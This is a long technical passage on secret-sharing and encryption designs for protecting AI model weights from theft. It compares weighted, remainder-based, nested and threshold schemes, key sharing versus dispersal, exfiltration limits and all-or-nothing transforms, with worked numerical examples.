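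*Communication efficient and strongly secure secret sharing schemes based on algebraic geometry codes* (Martínez-Peñas, 2016) defines degrees of strength. The blocks stay secret as long as their number plus the number of stolen shares does not exceed a limit, which is r for a scheme that is strong in Yamamoto's sense.

Strong schemes have the same share length as weak ones and leak the same total amount of information, so a dealer has little reason to accept a weak one. Packed sharing is one way to get a strong scheme. Iwamoto and Yamamoto found another that works for any access structure that has a ramp scheme. They start with a scheme in which each intermediate group learns some blocks completely and nothing about the rest, and they mix the blocks by a public formula before sharing them. With two blocks, the dealer can share their sum and their difference (modulo an odd prime), so a group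 recovering only one of these numbers still knows neither block.

Mixing can fail with other starting points. In the modulo 7 example with blocks as coefficients, some pairs of custodians recover a whole coefficient and others recover a relation between coefficients. If the dealer used the sum and the difference of the blocks as coefficients, custodians 3 and 4 would learn only the difference, but custodians 1 and 3 could calculate one of the blocks.

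### Model weights are not random numbers

Strong security assumes that the blocks are independent and that all their values are equally likely. Model weights meet neither condition, because training adjusts them together and they cluster around zero, which makes some values much more common than others.

This can undo the protection completely. Suppose a thief has the packed shares of custodians 3 and 4 and knows in advance that each block is either 2 or 5. The table pairs a0 = 2 with a1 = 5, which is allowed, and a0 = 5 with a1 = 3, which is not. The secret must therefore be a0 = 2 and a1 = 5, and the thief has learned all of it with one share fewer than the reconstruction threshold.

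The guarantee for t custodians does not have this weakness. Kaced (2011), in *Almost-perfect secret sharing*, points out that perfect secrecy holds whatever the probabilities of the secrets are, whereas the size of a partial leak depends on them. His example is a scheme for 1,000-bit secrets that fails only when the last 900 bits are all zero. This almost never happens with random secrets, but it happens routinely if users choose short passwords and the software pads them with zeros.

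For weights, the danger is greatest when the dealer shares the file in small pieces. Suppose the dealer uses packed sharing with t = 1 and r = 3 on two 16-bit weights at a time. A thief with two custodians' shares then learns one relation for each pair of weights, which leaves 65,536 candidates. If the developer had rounded the weights to 256 different values before storing them in 16 bits, only 65,536 pairs would be plausible, and each wrong pair would have about a 1 in 65,536 chance of satisfying the relation. The thief would be left with about two candidates per pair, which an ordinary computer could find.

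Two custodians in this scheme can learn at most 1 terabyte of information about the weights, whatever the weights look like. But the weights may contain less than 2 terabytes of information. If a program could compress them to 1.4 terabytes without loss, the two custodians might face only 0.4 terabytes of uncertainty instead of 1.

Compressing the weights before sharing them would make the blocks more like random numbers, though probably not fully random. Encrypting them first would make the blocks look random to anyone without the key. A third approach is the randomised method in *Universal Secure Multiplex Network Coding with Dependent and Non-Uniform Messages* (Matsumoto and Hayashi, 2011), which addresses the related problem of sending several messages over a tapped network. It can make the leak as small as desired even when the messages are neither uniform nor independent, which an earlier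 method without this randomisation could not guarantee. Unless the dealer takes a precaution like these, it is safest to assume that t custodians learn nothing and that any larger group may learn something useful.

### Choosing which groups learn what

Some recent schemes are designed to control which intermediate groups learn something about the secret, as well as how large those groups must be. Geil's "considerate" schemes arrange the participants in a grid whose rows are organisations of one kind and whose columns are organisations of another, so each participant belongs to one of each. For model custody, the rows might be companies and the columns countries.

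In one ramp scheme, 36 participants in a six-by-six grid share a secret of two blocks. Any 11 participants learn nothing, and any 25 can recover everything. For groups of 12 to 24, the result depends on who is missing. If the missing participants are the 12 where three rows cross four columns, the other 24 can recover at most one block. Some groups of 21 learn nothing, though the scheme guarantees this only for groups of up to 11. If the rows and columns represent companies and countries, an alliance that excludes a few companies in a few countries may therefore be unable to rebuild the secret.

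A larger scheme, designed for this purpose from the start, splits a secret of 16 blocks among 100 participants arranged in a ten-by-ten grid. If all the members of any eight-by-eight part of the grid are absent, the other 36 participants learn nothing about the secret. If only a five-by-five part is absent, the other 75 can recover at most 15 blocks.

Geil designs such schemes around the largest groups that learn nothing and pays little attention to t, the size up to which every group learns nothing. This suits a consortium worried about alliances among its members. It is less suitable against a thief, who can choose which custodians to attack and would look for the smallest group that learns something. The grids also need dozens of participants, and an arrangement for model weights may have only five.

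Geil (2026), in *On Relative Greedy Weights*, studies a thief who steals as few shares as possible to learn one block, then as few more as possible to learn another, and so on. The thief does this because they do not know how many more shares they will be able to steal, which is realistic for someone breaking into one custodian after another. The thief need not be short of computing power, since working out what a set of shares reveals is easy.

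In some schemes, a thief who learns the first blocks with as few shares as possible needs extra shares to learn later ones. In one example with 72 participants and a secret of five blocks, the smallest group that learns one block has 27 members, and the smallest that learns four has 43. A thief who starts with a smallest group of 27 and always adds the fewest shares that reveal another block needs 45 shares to learn four. The difference is only two shares, and it disappears at the fifth block, for which both approaches need 49.

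Polynomial schemes, including packed sharing, do not impose even this small burden. The first t shares reveal nothing, and each further share up to r gives the thief exactly one block's worth of information, whatever order the shares are collected in.

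## Weighted secret sharing

In Shamir's scheme, every share counts equally, whether an auditor or the developer holds it. In a weighted scheme, each custodian has a weight, and a group is authorised when its total weight reaches the reconstruction threshold r. If the weights are whole numbers and every group below r learns nothing, the privacy threshold t is r − 1. A threshold scheme is the special case in which every weight is 1.

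Weighted secret sharing works like the weighted voting used at shareholder meetings, the World Bank and the IMF (*Representation-Compatible Power Indices*, 2015), and much of its mathematics comes from the study of voting.

The arrangement of five custodians described earlier has the weights 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 and the threshold 6. Its 11 authorised sets follow from a shorter list of minimal ones, i.e., groups that can rebuild the key but could not if any member left. There are six of these:

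- the developer and both cloud providers (weight 7)
- the developer, one cloud provider and one auditor (weight 6, in four versions)
- both cloud providers and both auditors (weight 6)

The first group has a weight of 7, one above the threshold, but it is still minimal because removing even its lightest member, which has a weight of 2, would put it below the threshold.

### Weight and power

A custodian's weight can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose a developer and a cloud provider have weight 4 each, an auditor has weight 1, and the threshold is 5. No custodian reaches 5 alone, but any two do, so this is a 2-of-3 scheme. The auditor has a ninth of the total weight but as much power as each of the others. If the threshold rises to 6, the auditor's share becomes useless to everyone, including a thief, because the two heavy custodians reach 8 without it and either of them with the auditor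 reaches only 5.

The Banzhaf count measures a custodian's influence by counting the groups in which it is decisive, meaning that the group can rebuild the secret with that custodian but not without it. In the running example, the developer belongs to ten authorised sets. Only the set of all five custodians could still rebuild the secret without the developer, so the developer is decisive in the other nine.

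| Custodian | Weight | Fraction of total weight | Decisive at threshold 6 | Fraction of total count | Decisive at threshold 7 | Fraction of total count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 3 | 33% | 9 | 36% | 6 | 33% |
| Each cloud provider | 2 | 22% | 5 | 20% | 4 | 22% |
| Each auditor | 1 | 11% | 3 | 12% | 2 | 11% |

At threshold 7, influence matches weight exactly, but the developer also has a veto because the other four custodians' weights total only 6. If the developer's share were lost, the key could not be recovered. The Banzhaf count does not show this, so the designers should also check the list of minimal authorised sets.

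Weights also change the balance between theft and loss. With the same independent 5 percent chances of theft and loss as before, a thief has a 0.06 percent chance of getting the key in the running example, and the chance of losing the key is 1.2 percent. For 3-of-5, both figures were 0.12 percent. The weights halve the risk of theft but make loss ten times as likely, because the key is now lost if any of five pairs of custodians lose their shares. This is hardly an improvement if all the custodians are equally reliable. Weights make more sense when some custodians guard their shares better than others or should have more say.

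### Several Shamir shares per custodian

The simple way to build a weighted scheme, which goes back to Shamir's original paper, is to give each custodian of weight w a total of w ordinary shares. In the running example, the dealer draws a polynomial of degree at most 5 with the key at x = 0 and calculates its values at nine other points. The developer receives the first three values, each cloud provider two and each auditor one. A group of weight 6 has six points, which determine the polynomial. A group of weight 5 has only five points and learns nothing about the key, so the scheme has perfect secrecy.

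The drawback is that each custodian's share grows in proportion to its weight. For a 256-bit data key, the developer stores 96 bytes, each cloud provider 64 and each auditor 32, or 288 bytes altogether. This is trivial, but large weights can make the method resource-intensive. *Cryptography with Weights* (Garg, Jain and colleagues, 2023) calls the method virtualization, because it treats a custodian of weight w as w imaginary custodians, and notes that computation and communication can also grow by a factor of w.

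With few custodians, the dealer can often avoid large weights. Suppose the five custodians divide control by percentages, say 34, 22, 21, 12 and 11, with a threshold of 60. Using these percentages as weights would require 100 Shamir shares. The lightest authorised sets total 66 and the heaviest unauthorised one totals 57, and the authorised sets are exactly those of the running example. The weights 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 therefore produce the same authorised sets with only nine shares. No smaller whole numbers would work. An auditor's share is sometimes decisive, so an auditor needs a weight of at least 1. Replacing an auditor with a cloud provider can make an unauthorised set authorised, so a provider needs a weight of at least 2. By the same reasoning, the developer needs at least 3.

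A computer search has settled how large the weights need to be for small groups. *On minimum sum representations for weighted voting games* (Kurz, 2011) counts 117 distinct weighted rules for five custodians, treating two rules as the same if they differ only in who holds which position. Each can be written with no weight above 5 and a total of at most 15, so no custodian needs more than five Shamir shares, or 160 bytes for a data key. According to *On minimum integer representations of weighted games* (2011), every weighted rule with fewer than eight participants has a minimum set of whole-number weights, so shortening one custodian's share never requires lengthening another's.

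The numbers rise quickly with more custodians. For nine custodians, Kurz found 993,061,482 rules. Some need a single custodian to have a weight of 110, and others need weights that add up to 568. The heaviest custodian's share of a data key could then be 3,520 bytes long, which is still very small.

### Sharing by remainders

Another family of schemes uses the Chinese remainder theorem. An unknown whole number can be recovered from its remainders when divided by two or more numbers, provided that no two of the divisors have a common factor greater than 1 and the unknown number is smaller than the product of the divisors. The remainder from a larger divisor gives more information. Asmuth and Bloom presented a threshold scheme of this kind in 1983, and Iftene and Boureanu later extended the approach to custodians with unequal weights in *Weighted Threshold Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese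 Remainder Theorem*.

Suppose a large custodian should be able to rebuild a secret between 0 and 4 with either of two small ones, but the two small ones together should not.

1. The dealer chooses the modulus 5 for the secret, 101 for the large custodian, and 11 and 13 for the small ones. No two of these numbers have a common factor.
2. The secret is 3. The dealer hides it by adding a random multiple of 5, here 5·150, which gives 753. This is called lifting the secret. The random multiplier lies between 0 and 221, so the lifted number is never more than 4 + 5·221 = 1109. It therefore stays below 101·11 = 1111, the smallest product of moduli in any authorised set.
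3. Each custodian receives the remainder after division by its own modulus. The shares are 46, 5 and 12.
4. An authorised set looks for the only number in the permitted range that leaves its members' remainders. Dividing that number by 5 leaves the secret.

The large custodian knows that the lifted number is 46 plus a multiple of 101. One small custodian knows that it leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. The first number that meets both conditions is 753, and the next, 753 + 1111 = 1864, is out of range. Pairing the large custodian with the other small custodian, who knows that the number leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 13, also gives 753. Either pair then divides 753 by 5 and takes the remainder, 3, as the secret.

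The two small custodians can work out only that the lifted number has a remainder of 38 when divided by 11·13 = 143, which leaves eight candidates.

| Lifted number | 38 | 181 | 324 | 467 | 610 | 753 | 896 | 1039 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The secrets 1, 3 and 4 each appear twice, but 0 and 2 appear only once. If all five secrets were equally likely at first, the two small custodians now give 1, 3 and 4 a probability of 25 percent each, and 0 and 2 a probability of 12.5 percent each. They have learned something about the secret, so the scheme does not have perfect secrecy.

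It can still have statistical secrecy, which means that an unauthorised group's shares have almost the same probabilities whatever the secret is. As the table shows, the candidates run through all five secrets before repeating any, so the number of times each secret appears differs by at most one. A difference of one is large among eight candidates but would be negligible among billions. The protection does not depend on the thief's computing power.

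The imperfection comes from using whole numbers. *Constructing Ideal Secret Sharing Schemes based on Chinese Remainder Theorem* (Ning, Miao and colleagues, 2018) uses remainders of polynomials instead and gets perfect secrecy. Shamir's scheme is a special case, because dividing f(x) by x − 2 leaves the remainder f(2), which is custodian 2's Shamir share. The paper also gives a weighted version.

### Why short shares need a gap

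The whole-number version is still of interest because its shares can be much shorter than those of the plain method. This requires a gap between the privacy and reconstruction thresholds, as in a ramp scheme.

Garg and colleagues prove that the scheme always recovers the right secret if the lifted number stays below the smallest product of moduli in an authorised set. They also show that changing the secret can change the probabilities of an unauthorised group's shares by at most the largest product of moduli in an unauthorised set, divided by the number of possible multipliers. In the example this bound is 143/222, or about 64 percent, which guarantees very little.

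For a 256-bit key, a sensible target is a difference of at most 2^−128. The number of multipliers must then be at least 2^128 times the largest unauthorised product. Lifting a 256-bit secret adds another factor of 2^256, so the smallest authorised product must be at least about 2^384 times the largest unauthorised one.

Suppose each unit of weight adds c bits to a custodian's modulus. The product of the moduli is about c·r bits for a group of weight r and about c·t bits for a group of weight t, so c·(r − t) must be at least 384. If the gap r − t is 384 or more, one bit per unit of weight is enough. This is the main secret-sharing result in the paper by Garg and colleagues, who state it as a share size of O(w) bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of the weight w.

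The saving can be large. In a network with a total weight of 3,000, where thieves hold at most 1,000 and at least 1,500 is available to rebuild the secret, the gap is 500. A participant of weight 30 then stores about 30 bits, compared with 7,680 bits under the plain method. Garg and colleagues designed the scheme for systems such as blockchains, where participants' stakes differ widely and such gaps are reasonable.

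One disadvantage is that lifted numbers grow whenever custodians add shares, as they do when they refresh their old shares by adding a sharing of zero. In the example, if they add zero in the lifted form 400 = 5·80, the new lifted number is 1153. The large custodian and the one with modulus 13 still recover 1153 and the secret 3, because 1153 is less than 101·13 = 1313. But the large custodian and the one with modulus 11 can only distinguish numbers below 101·11 = 1111, so they get 1153 − 1111 = 42 and conclude that the secret is 2. To prevent this, the dealer has to leave enough room for all the planned refreshes, or the custodians have to shrink the number again. Garg and colleagues do both in their protocols for computing on shared data. Shamir shares don't have this problem, because every addition stays within the same finite field.

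### Rounding and noise

Benhamouda, Halevi and Stambler (2023), in *Weighted Secret Sharing from Wiretap Channels*, express both thresholds as fractions of the total weight. A group holding at least a fraction β can recover the secret, and a group holding at most a fraction α learns nothing. The gap between the thresholds is ε = β − α.

Their simpler scheme rounds the weights. Because there is a gap between the two thresholds, rounding is safe as long as the total error in a group's weight is too small to move the group from one threshold to the other. The dealer can therefore replace large weights with smaller ones, then use packed sharing to divide the secret into blocks. The size of the shares grows in proportion to the number of custodians or the length of the secret, whichever is larger, divided by ε, and no longer depends on the size of the original weights.

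Their other scheme comes from the theory of wiretap channels, which studies how to send a message that the intended receiver can read but an eavesdropper with a noisier connection cannot.

1. The dealer encodes the secret with redundancy, so that it remains readable if some bits are wrong.
2. Each custodian receives a random string of noise as its share. A heavier custodian's string contains more ones.
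3. The dealer adds all the noise to the encoded secret, flipping a bit for each one, and publishes the result.
4. A group removes its own members' noise. If the absent custodians have little weight, few errors remain and the group can correct them. If they have a lot of weight, the message is too noisy to reveal anything useful.

The dealer must choose the amount of noise carefully because two flips of the same bit cancel out. If each custodian's flip rate were equal to its fraction of the total weight, two custodians of weight 13 would together flip fewer bits than one of weight 24. The dealer can avoid this by building each custodian's noise from equally noisy strings, one per unit of weight. The noise of any group then depends only on its total weight.

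In this scheme, the length of a share depends on the gap and the desired security but not on the weights or the number of custodians. The length increases steeply as the gap shrinks.

Farràs and Guiot (2025) note that in the best general scheme with perfect secrecy and no gap, share length grows as n^O(log n) for n participants, which may be faster than any fixed power of n. In *Weighted Cryptography with Weight-Independent Complexity*, Goel, Sasmal and Wang (2026) seek schemes whose complexity does not depend on the participants' weights.

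### Checking weighted shares

The remainder scheme of Garg and colleagues assumes an honest dealer. Feldman's check cannot be applied to it directly, because the check works modulo one fixed number and the custodians' shares are remainders modulo different numbers. To show that a share is correct, the dealer would have to prove that the lifted number equals the share plus some multiple of the custodian's modulus. But if this equation is checked only modulo a fixed number, a dishonest dealer can always find a multiple that makes a false share fit.

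*Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (Shehata, Han and Thyagarajan, 2025) solves this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The dealer proves that the share and the multiple are both small enough that no wrap-around occurs. The dealer splits larger lifted numbers into pieces and handles them in the same way.

They estimate the benefit for Ethereum, a blockchain whose participants have very unequal stakes. Feldman's check with several Shamir shares per participant would require the dealer to broadcast 219,200 bytes and send another 131,520 privately. Their scheme reduces these figures to 12,640 and 28,528. But generating the proof took more than five minutes for only four participants in their test, and they expect it to take hours for Ethereum. They conclude it is currently too slow for practical use, though they had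 not optimised their software.

Feldman's check works unchanged with the plain method. In the running example, the dealer publishes six numbers, one for each coefficient of the polynomial, and the developer checks three values instead of one. With Pedersen's version, the shares would total 576 bytes.

### Five custodians and a 256-bit key

None of these savings help in the running example, where t = 5 and r = 6. The gap is only 1, so each unit of weight takes 384 bits in the remainder scheme, compared with 256 for a Shamir share. The rounding scheme replaces the total weight of 9 with 258, because its formula is meant for large weights. The table gives approximate share lengths in bytes.

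| Method | Developer | Each cloud provider | Each auditor | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several Shamir shares | 96 | 64 | 32 | 288 |
| Remainders | 144 | 96 | 48 | 432 |
| Rounding and packed sharing | 172 | 114 | 58 | 516 |
| Noise | 594,000 or more | 594,000 or more | 594,000 or more | 3 million or more |

The figure for noise comes from the share length in Benhamouda and colleagues' security proof, with a gap of one ninth and an error of about 2^−128. A more careful analysis might lower it, but hardly as far as 96 bytes.

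The designers could widen the gap by lowering t to 3. The remainder scheme would then need only 128 bits per unit of weight, or 144 bytes in all. An ordinary 3-of-5 scheme also meets these requirements, because every group of weight 6 or more has at least three members and every group of weight 3 or less has at most two. The 3-of-5 scheme takes 160 bytes, only 16 more, and has perfect secrecy against groups of one or two. However, some groups of weight 4 or 5 could rebuild the key, whereas in the remainder scheme they would still face at least about 2^128 candidates.

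The plain method is therefore the best choice for a data key and a handful of custodians, and it is also easier to check and refresh. If the custodians shared the 2 terabytes of model weights instead, the plain method would require 6 terabytes of storage from the developer and 18 across all five custodians. The remainder scheme would not reduce this without a gap, because each unit of weight would still have to cover the length of the whole secret.

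### A rule that weights cannot express

Some sensible rules do not correspond to any set of weights, which limits weighted schemes more than share length does. For example, suppose two developers and two auditors guard a jointly owned model, and rebuilding the key requires at least one developer and at least one auditor. This rule prevents the developers from acting without outside scrutiny and the auditors from taking the model themselves, and the key can still be rebuilt if one custodian on each side loses its share.

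An ordinary threshold does not work. With 2-of-4, the two developers could rebuild the key on their own, and with 3-of-4, one developer and one auditor could not. Unequal weights do not help either. Call the developers' weights d1 and d2, the auditors' a1 and a2, and the threshold r. Two of the groups that must succeed give the conditions

- d1 + a1 ≥ r
- d2 + a2 ≥ r

Adding them gives d1 + d2 + a1 + a2 ≥ 2r. But the two developers must fail, and so must the two auditors:

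- d1 + d2 < r
- a1 + a2 < r

Adding these gives d1 + d2 + a1 + a2 < 2r, which contradicts the first result. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, even if they are fractions or negative numbers.

*Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (Leichter and Benaloh, 1988) gives a closely related example in which participants A and B together can rebuild the secret, and so can C and D. The two rules are duals, meaning that the coalitions that can block reconstruction under one are those that can reconstruct under the other. Under the 1988 rule, a coalition can block reconstruction if it includes at least one of A and B and at least one of C and D.

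Weights can express a rule for up to five custodians exactly when every pair of custodians can be ranked. One custodian ranks at least as high as another if replacing the other with it never turns an authorised set into an unauthorised one. Every weighted rule passes this test, because its custodians can be ranked by weight. Kurz's counts show that every rule for up to five custodians that passes also has weights. With six custodians, 60 of the 1,171 rules that pass have no weights.

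A developer and an auditor fail this test under the two-group rule. Someone with a developer's share needs an auditor's, and vice versa, so neither custodian ranks above the other, but they are not interchangeable. Of the 208 distinct rules for five custodians, 91 cannot be expressed with weights.

### Nested sharing

The two-group rule is easy to implement by sharing the key in two stages. The dealer first splits the key into two parts, both needed to recover it, then shares one part within each group.

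1. The dealer splits the key as in the two-holder scheme. The random string is the developers' part, and the combined string is the auditors' part.
2. Both developers receive a copy of the developers' part.
3. Both auditors receive a copy of the auditors' part.

Any developer and any auditor together have both parts and can recover the key. Both developers hold one part and both auditors hold the other, so neither pair can learn anything about the key on its own. Each share is 32 bytes, the shortest possible.

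The same approach works for every rule in which adding members never makes an authorised set unauthorised. Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* (1995) describes Leichter and Benaloh's method as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. The dealer splits a value at each "and" gate into parts that are all needed to recover it, and copies the value at each "or" gate. Working from the key down to the custodians always produces a scheme with perfect secrecy.

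A complicated rule may require many gates and long shares, but five custodians are too few for this to be a serious problem. Nir (2026), in *Resolving the Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing*, proves that any rule for n custodians needs at most 2^(⌈n/2⌉ − 1) + 1 bits per custodian for each bit of the secret, where ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. For five custodians this is 5 bits, so 160 bytes per custodian are enough for a data key under any rule. For nine it is 17 bits, or 544 bytes, far less than the 3,520 bytes the plain method can require for a weighted rule.

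A practical weakness of copies is that the dealer cannot tell from a leaked string which holder leaked it. The dealer can instead use a threshold scheme inside a group. With the original five custodians, for example, the dealer could share one part 2-of-3 among the developer and the two cloud providers and give each auditor a copy of the other part. Every custodian would store 32 bytes, and any one could lose its share without destroying the key. Unlike in the weighted arrangement, the developer and both cloud providers could not rebuild the key without an auditor. No choice of weights would produce the same access rule as this scheme.

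## Splitting the decryption key or splitting the weights

Custodians can hold shares of the data key (key sharing), shares of the weights (weight sharing), or fragments of the encrypted weights along with shares of the key (dispersal). All three designs can follow the same 3-of-5 rule, but they differ in how much data the custodians store, how much a thief has to move, and what a single breach exposes. The example is again 2 terabytes of weights and five custodians.

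### Key sharing

In key sharing, the developer encrypts the weights once and splits only the 256-bit data key. Running the model requires three key shares, 96 bytes in all, and one copy of the encrypted file.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that would suit this design. Each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix in one layer) is encrypted under its own random key. A master key encrypts these keys, which are stored in the file, so the custodians would need to split only the master key. The format adds 178 kilobytes to a model with 32 billion parameters. Loading one 300-megabyte tensor took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took 0.055 seconds and copying data in memory took most of the rest. At that decryption speed, 2 terabytes would take about six minutes to decrypt.

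Zhu and colleagues assume that a trustworthy service guards the master key, and they leave the key's protection out of scope. Key sharing would provide that protection. They also consider the encrypted file safe to post publicly, but the names and shapes of its tensors remain readable and would reveal much of the architecture. Anyone who downloaded the file would also need only 96 bytes of key material to recover the model.

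The encrypted file also needs protection against loss. The key survives the loss of any two custodians. For the file to survive the loss of any two storage sites, the developer has to keep copies at three, which takes 6 terabytes in all.

### Weight sharing

In weight sharing, the dealer applies Shamir's scheme to the weights. As in the earlier calculation, the five custodians store 10 terabytes in total, and three of them must send 6 terabytes in total to the machine that rebuilds the model. In return, one or two custodians together learn nothing even if someone breaks the cipher, and there is no short key to steal. A ramp scheme would reduce the storage and transfer but would sacrifice some secrecy or durability.

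To refresh the shares, each custodian sends a value as long as its share to each of the other four, which makes 20 messages. The messages total 640 bytes for a data key and 40 terabytes for the weights.

At least one company sells weight sharing as a product. PRIVATE.ME says its *Xguard* splits weights 2-of-3 across Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and that this requires storing three times the size of the model and downloading twice its size. At the speed the company claims, rebuilding 2 terabytes would take about three and a half hours. By the company's description, every share comes with a fingerprint of each 4-megabyte chunk of the weights and the key for calculating that fingerprint. If so, a single cloud provider could test whether a chunk is identical to one in a public model, and the product would fall short of perfect secrecy, although the company claims that one share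 reveals nothing. The provider could not work out an unknown chunk this way.

### Dispersal

An erasure code adds redundancy to a file so that it can be rebuilt from only some of its fragments. For example, a 2-of-3 code can cut a file into halves A and B and make a third fragment by combining them bit by bit. Any two fragments can rebuild the file. Rabin's method, from *Efficient Dispersal of Information for Security, Load Balancing, and Fault Tolerance* (1989), works for any number of fragments n and any threshold r. Each fragment is 1/r as long as the file. Like a ramp scheme with t = 0, the method protects only against loss.

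In 1993, Krawczyk, in *Secret Sharing Made Short*, combined Rabin's method with encryption and Shamir's scheme.

1. The dealer draws a data key and encrypts the weights.
2. An erasure code turns the encrypted file into five fragments of 0.67 terabytes, any three of which can rebuild it.
3. The dealer shares the data key 3-of-5.
4. Each custodian receives one fragment and one key share.

The five custodians store 3.3 terabytes in total. Krawczyk also uses a 3-of-5 example and calculates 66 percent extra storage, compared with 400 percent for ordinary secret sharing.

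The shares can be this short because the secrecy is computational: two custodians cannot efficiently learn anything about the weights, though they might with unlimited computing power. Dispersal is as safe as the cipher it uses, because any program that could tell from two custodians' shares which of two models the dealer had shared could also be used to attack the cipher. The attacker would cut an encrypted model into fragments, invent two random key shares, and give the program these key shares with two of the fragments. The program would work as usual, because two real key shares also look like random numbers unrelated to the key.

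Krawczyk points out that once custodians reconstruct a key, they can decrypt everything encrypted under it, past and future. A developer should therefore use a new data key for each version of the model.

A custodian might also return an altered fragment. To detect this, the dealer can give every custodian a list of 32-byte fingerprints, one for each fragment. If most custodians are honest, the altered fragment won't match its fingerprint in the majority's list. The list is only 160 bytes.

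| | Key sharing | Weight sharing | Dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, if any two sites can fail | 6 TB | 10 TB | 3.3 TB |
| What a thief must move | 2 TB from one site and 32 bytes from each of three | 2 TB from each of three sites | 0.67 TB and 32 bytes from each of three sites |
| What one breached custodian gives away | One key share and perhaps the whole encrypted file | One share, which reveals nothing | One encrypted fragment and one key share |
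| What the thief still needs | 64 bytes, if this custodian had the file | 4 TB | 1.33 TB and 64 bytes |

### Limits on outbound traffic

If each site allowed only 1 gigabyte a day to leave, a key share would still get out in a few milliseconds, while a 0.67-terabyte fragment of the weights would take 1.8 years and 2 terabytes would take 5.5 years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a physical limit of this kind around systems that hold weights.

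With key sharing, the limit helps only if it applies to every copy of the encrypted file. A thief who finds one copy on a public site or a mislaid backup tape no longer has to move anything large past the limit. Weight sharing and dispersal need limits at only three of the five sites, because any three custodians then include at least one whose data can leave only slowly.

But the limits also slow down the custodians. To refresh shares of the weights, each site would have to send out 8 terabytes, which would take 22 years. Rebuilding the model over the network would take five and a half years, so the custodians would have to transport disks instead. Key sharing avoids this if the encrypted file stays in the data centre where the model runs, because only key shares have to be sent. Key sharing therefore suits a model in regular use better, while dispersal or weight sharing is better for an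 archived one.

The thief also may not need to move everything. Shamir's scheme treats each small block of the file separately, so a thief with access to three sites can take the same tenth of each share and rebuild a tenth of the weights. Refreshing the shares doesn't prevent this if the thief takes the matching parts between two refreshes. Ordinary encryption and erasure codes usually work block by block too.

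### Making a partial theft useless

An all-or-nothing transform rewrites a file so that anyone with all of it can easily recover the original, but anyone missing even one block learns nothing useful. The simplest example hides one bit in a string of ten random bits, chosen to have an odd number of ones if the hidden bit is 1 and an even number if it is 0. Someone with only nine of the ten bits learns nothing about the hidden bit.

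Rivest, in *All-or-Nothing Encryption and the Package Transform*, gave an efficient version for long files in 1997.

1. Draw a random key and use it to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Combine each result, bit by bit, with the block of the file that has the same number. This scrambles the file.
3. Calculate a fingerprint of each scrambled block by a public method that also depends on the block's number.
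4. Combine all the fingerprints with the random key and add the result as a final block.

Anyone who has every block can recalculate the fingerprints, remove them from the final block to recover the random key, and unscramble the file. A 2-terabyte model contains 125 billion 16-byte blocks, and a thief who is missing just one of them can't calculate its fingerprint and is left with 2^128 possible keys.

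The finished package contains its own key, so this is not encryption. Rivest intended it as a step before encryption, to slow down attackers who try every key. To test one key against an 8-megabyte message, an attacker would have to decrypt the whole message instead of one block, which is about a million times as much work. The extra work was useful when export rules restricted some users to 40-bit keys. It no longer matters with a 256-bit key, but protection against partial theft is still useful.

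The transform works particularly well with dispersal. If the erasure code stores each third of the encrypted file unchanged in one of the fragments, a thief who smuggles out three key shares and one of those fragments can decrypt a third of the model. But if the developer applies the transform before encrypting, the thief can't recover any of the weights, even with the key and two fragments.

Packaging the file does less for key sharing. A thief who controls the site with the whole encrypted file and also has the data key can undo the package there and send out whichever weights they want. With dispersal, no single custodian's site has enough of the file to do this.

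Packaging roughly triples the work of encrypting and decrypting, so the six minutes become about 18. A program can no longer decrypt single tensors, and one damaged block probably ruins the whole file. Rivest's definition may also be too weak. It covers each block of the original file separately, so it would allow a transform that reveals a relation between two blocks. Bellare and Boldyreva (2000) found that another of Rivest's schemes, which hides message packets among fake ones, can be attacked even if its transform meets his definition. They proved that scheme secure when the transform is OAEP, a padding method from public-key encryption that closely resembles the package transform. A developer would do better to use OAEP or another transform with a comparable proof.

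### Big keys

Making the key enormous can also make a short theft useless. In big-key encryption, the key might be 1 terabyte of random bits, assuming that malware can send out only part of it unnoticed. Encryption has to read very little of the key, or it would be too slow.

1. The sender draws a random number and hashes it to choose 500 positions in the big key.
2. The sender reads the bits at those positions.
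3. Hashing these bits together with the random number gives an ordinary short key, which encrypts the file. The random number is stored beside the encrypted file.

Suppose malware has already sent out 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the key. If it copied a tenth of the bits, the thief would know those and guess the rest, getting about 55 percent of all the bits right. The malware can do better by sending a rough description of the whole key that is correct at about 68 percent of the positions. Even then, the chance of getting all 500 bits right is only about 2^−274. If half of the key has leaked, the chance rises to about 2^−84, and the sender should read more bits. *Defending Against Key Exfiltration* (Bellare and Dai, 2018) significantly reduces the number of reads required for a given level of security.

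However, the guarantee covers only what the malware sent out before the sender encrypted the file. Malware still present afterwards can read the random number, calculate the short key and send out just 32 bytes. A big key therefore does little to protect a model that has been in storage for months. It is more useful for the next version, if the thief has lost access before the developer encrypts it. Splitting the big key 3-of-5 would also take 5 terabytes, which is more storage than dispersal needs for the weights.

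### A private key that never exists whole

In both key sharing and dispersal, the machine that combines three key shares obtains the data key. Threshold decryption lets the custodians use a key without assembling it. It relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but decrypting requires the matching private key. The custodians hold shares of the private key.

The numbers from the earlier Shamir example show how this works. The private key is 7, and custodians 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 3, 9 and 3. The public key is 2^7 = 13, modulo 23. Suppose the developer wants to encrypt the number 6, which stands for a data key.

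1. The developer draws a random number, 3, and stores 2^3 = 8 and 6·13^3 = 3 (all modulo 23) beside the encrypted weights.
2. Each custodian raises 8 to the power of its share. The results are 6, 9 and 6.
3. The machine that wants the data key combines these results, using the interpolation coefficients 3, −3 and 1 as exponents. It gets 6^3 · 9^−3 · 6 = 12, which equals 13^3.
4. It divides 3 by 12, modulo 23, and gets 6.

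The machine has recovered the data key, but neither it nor any custodian has calculated the private key.

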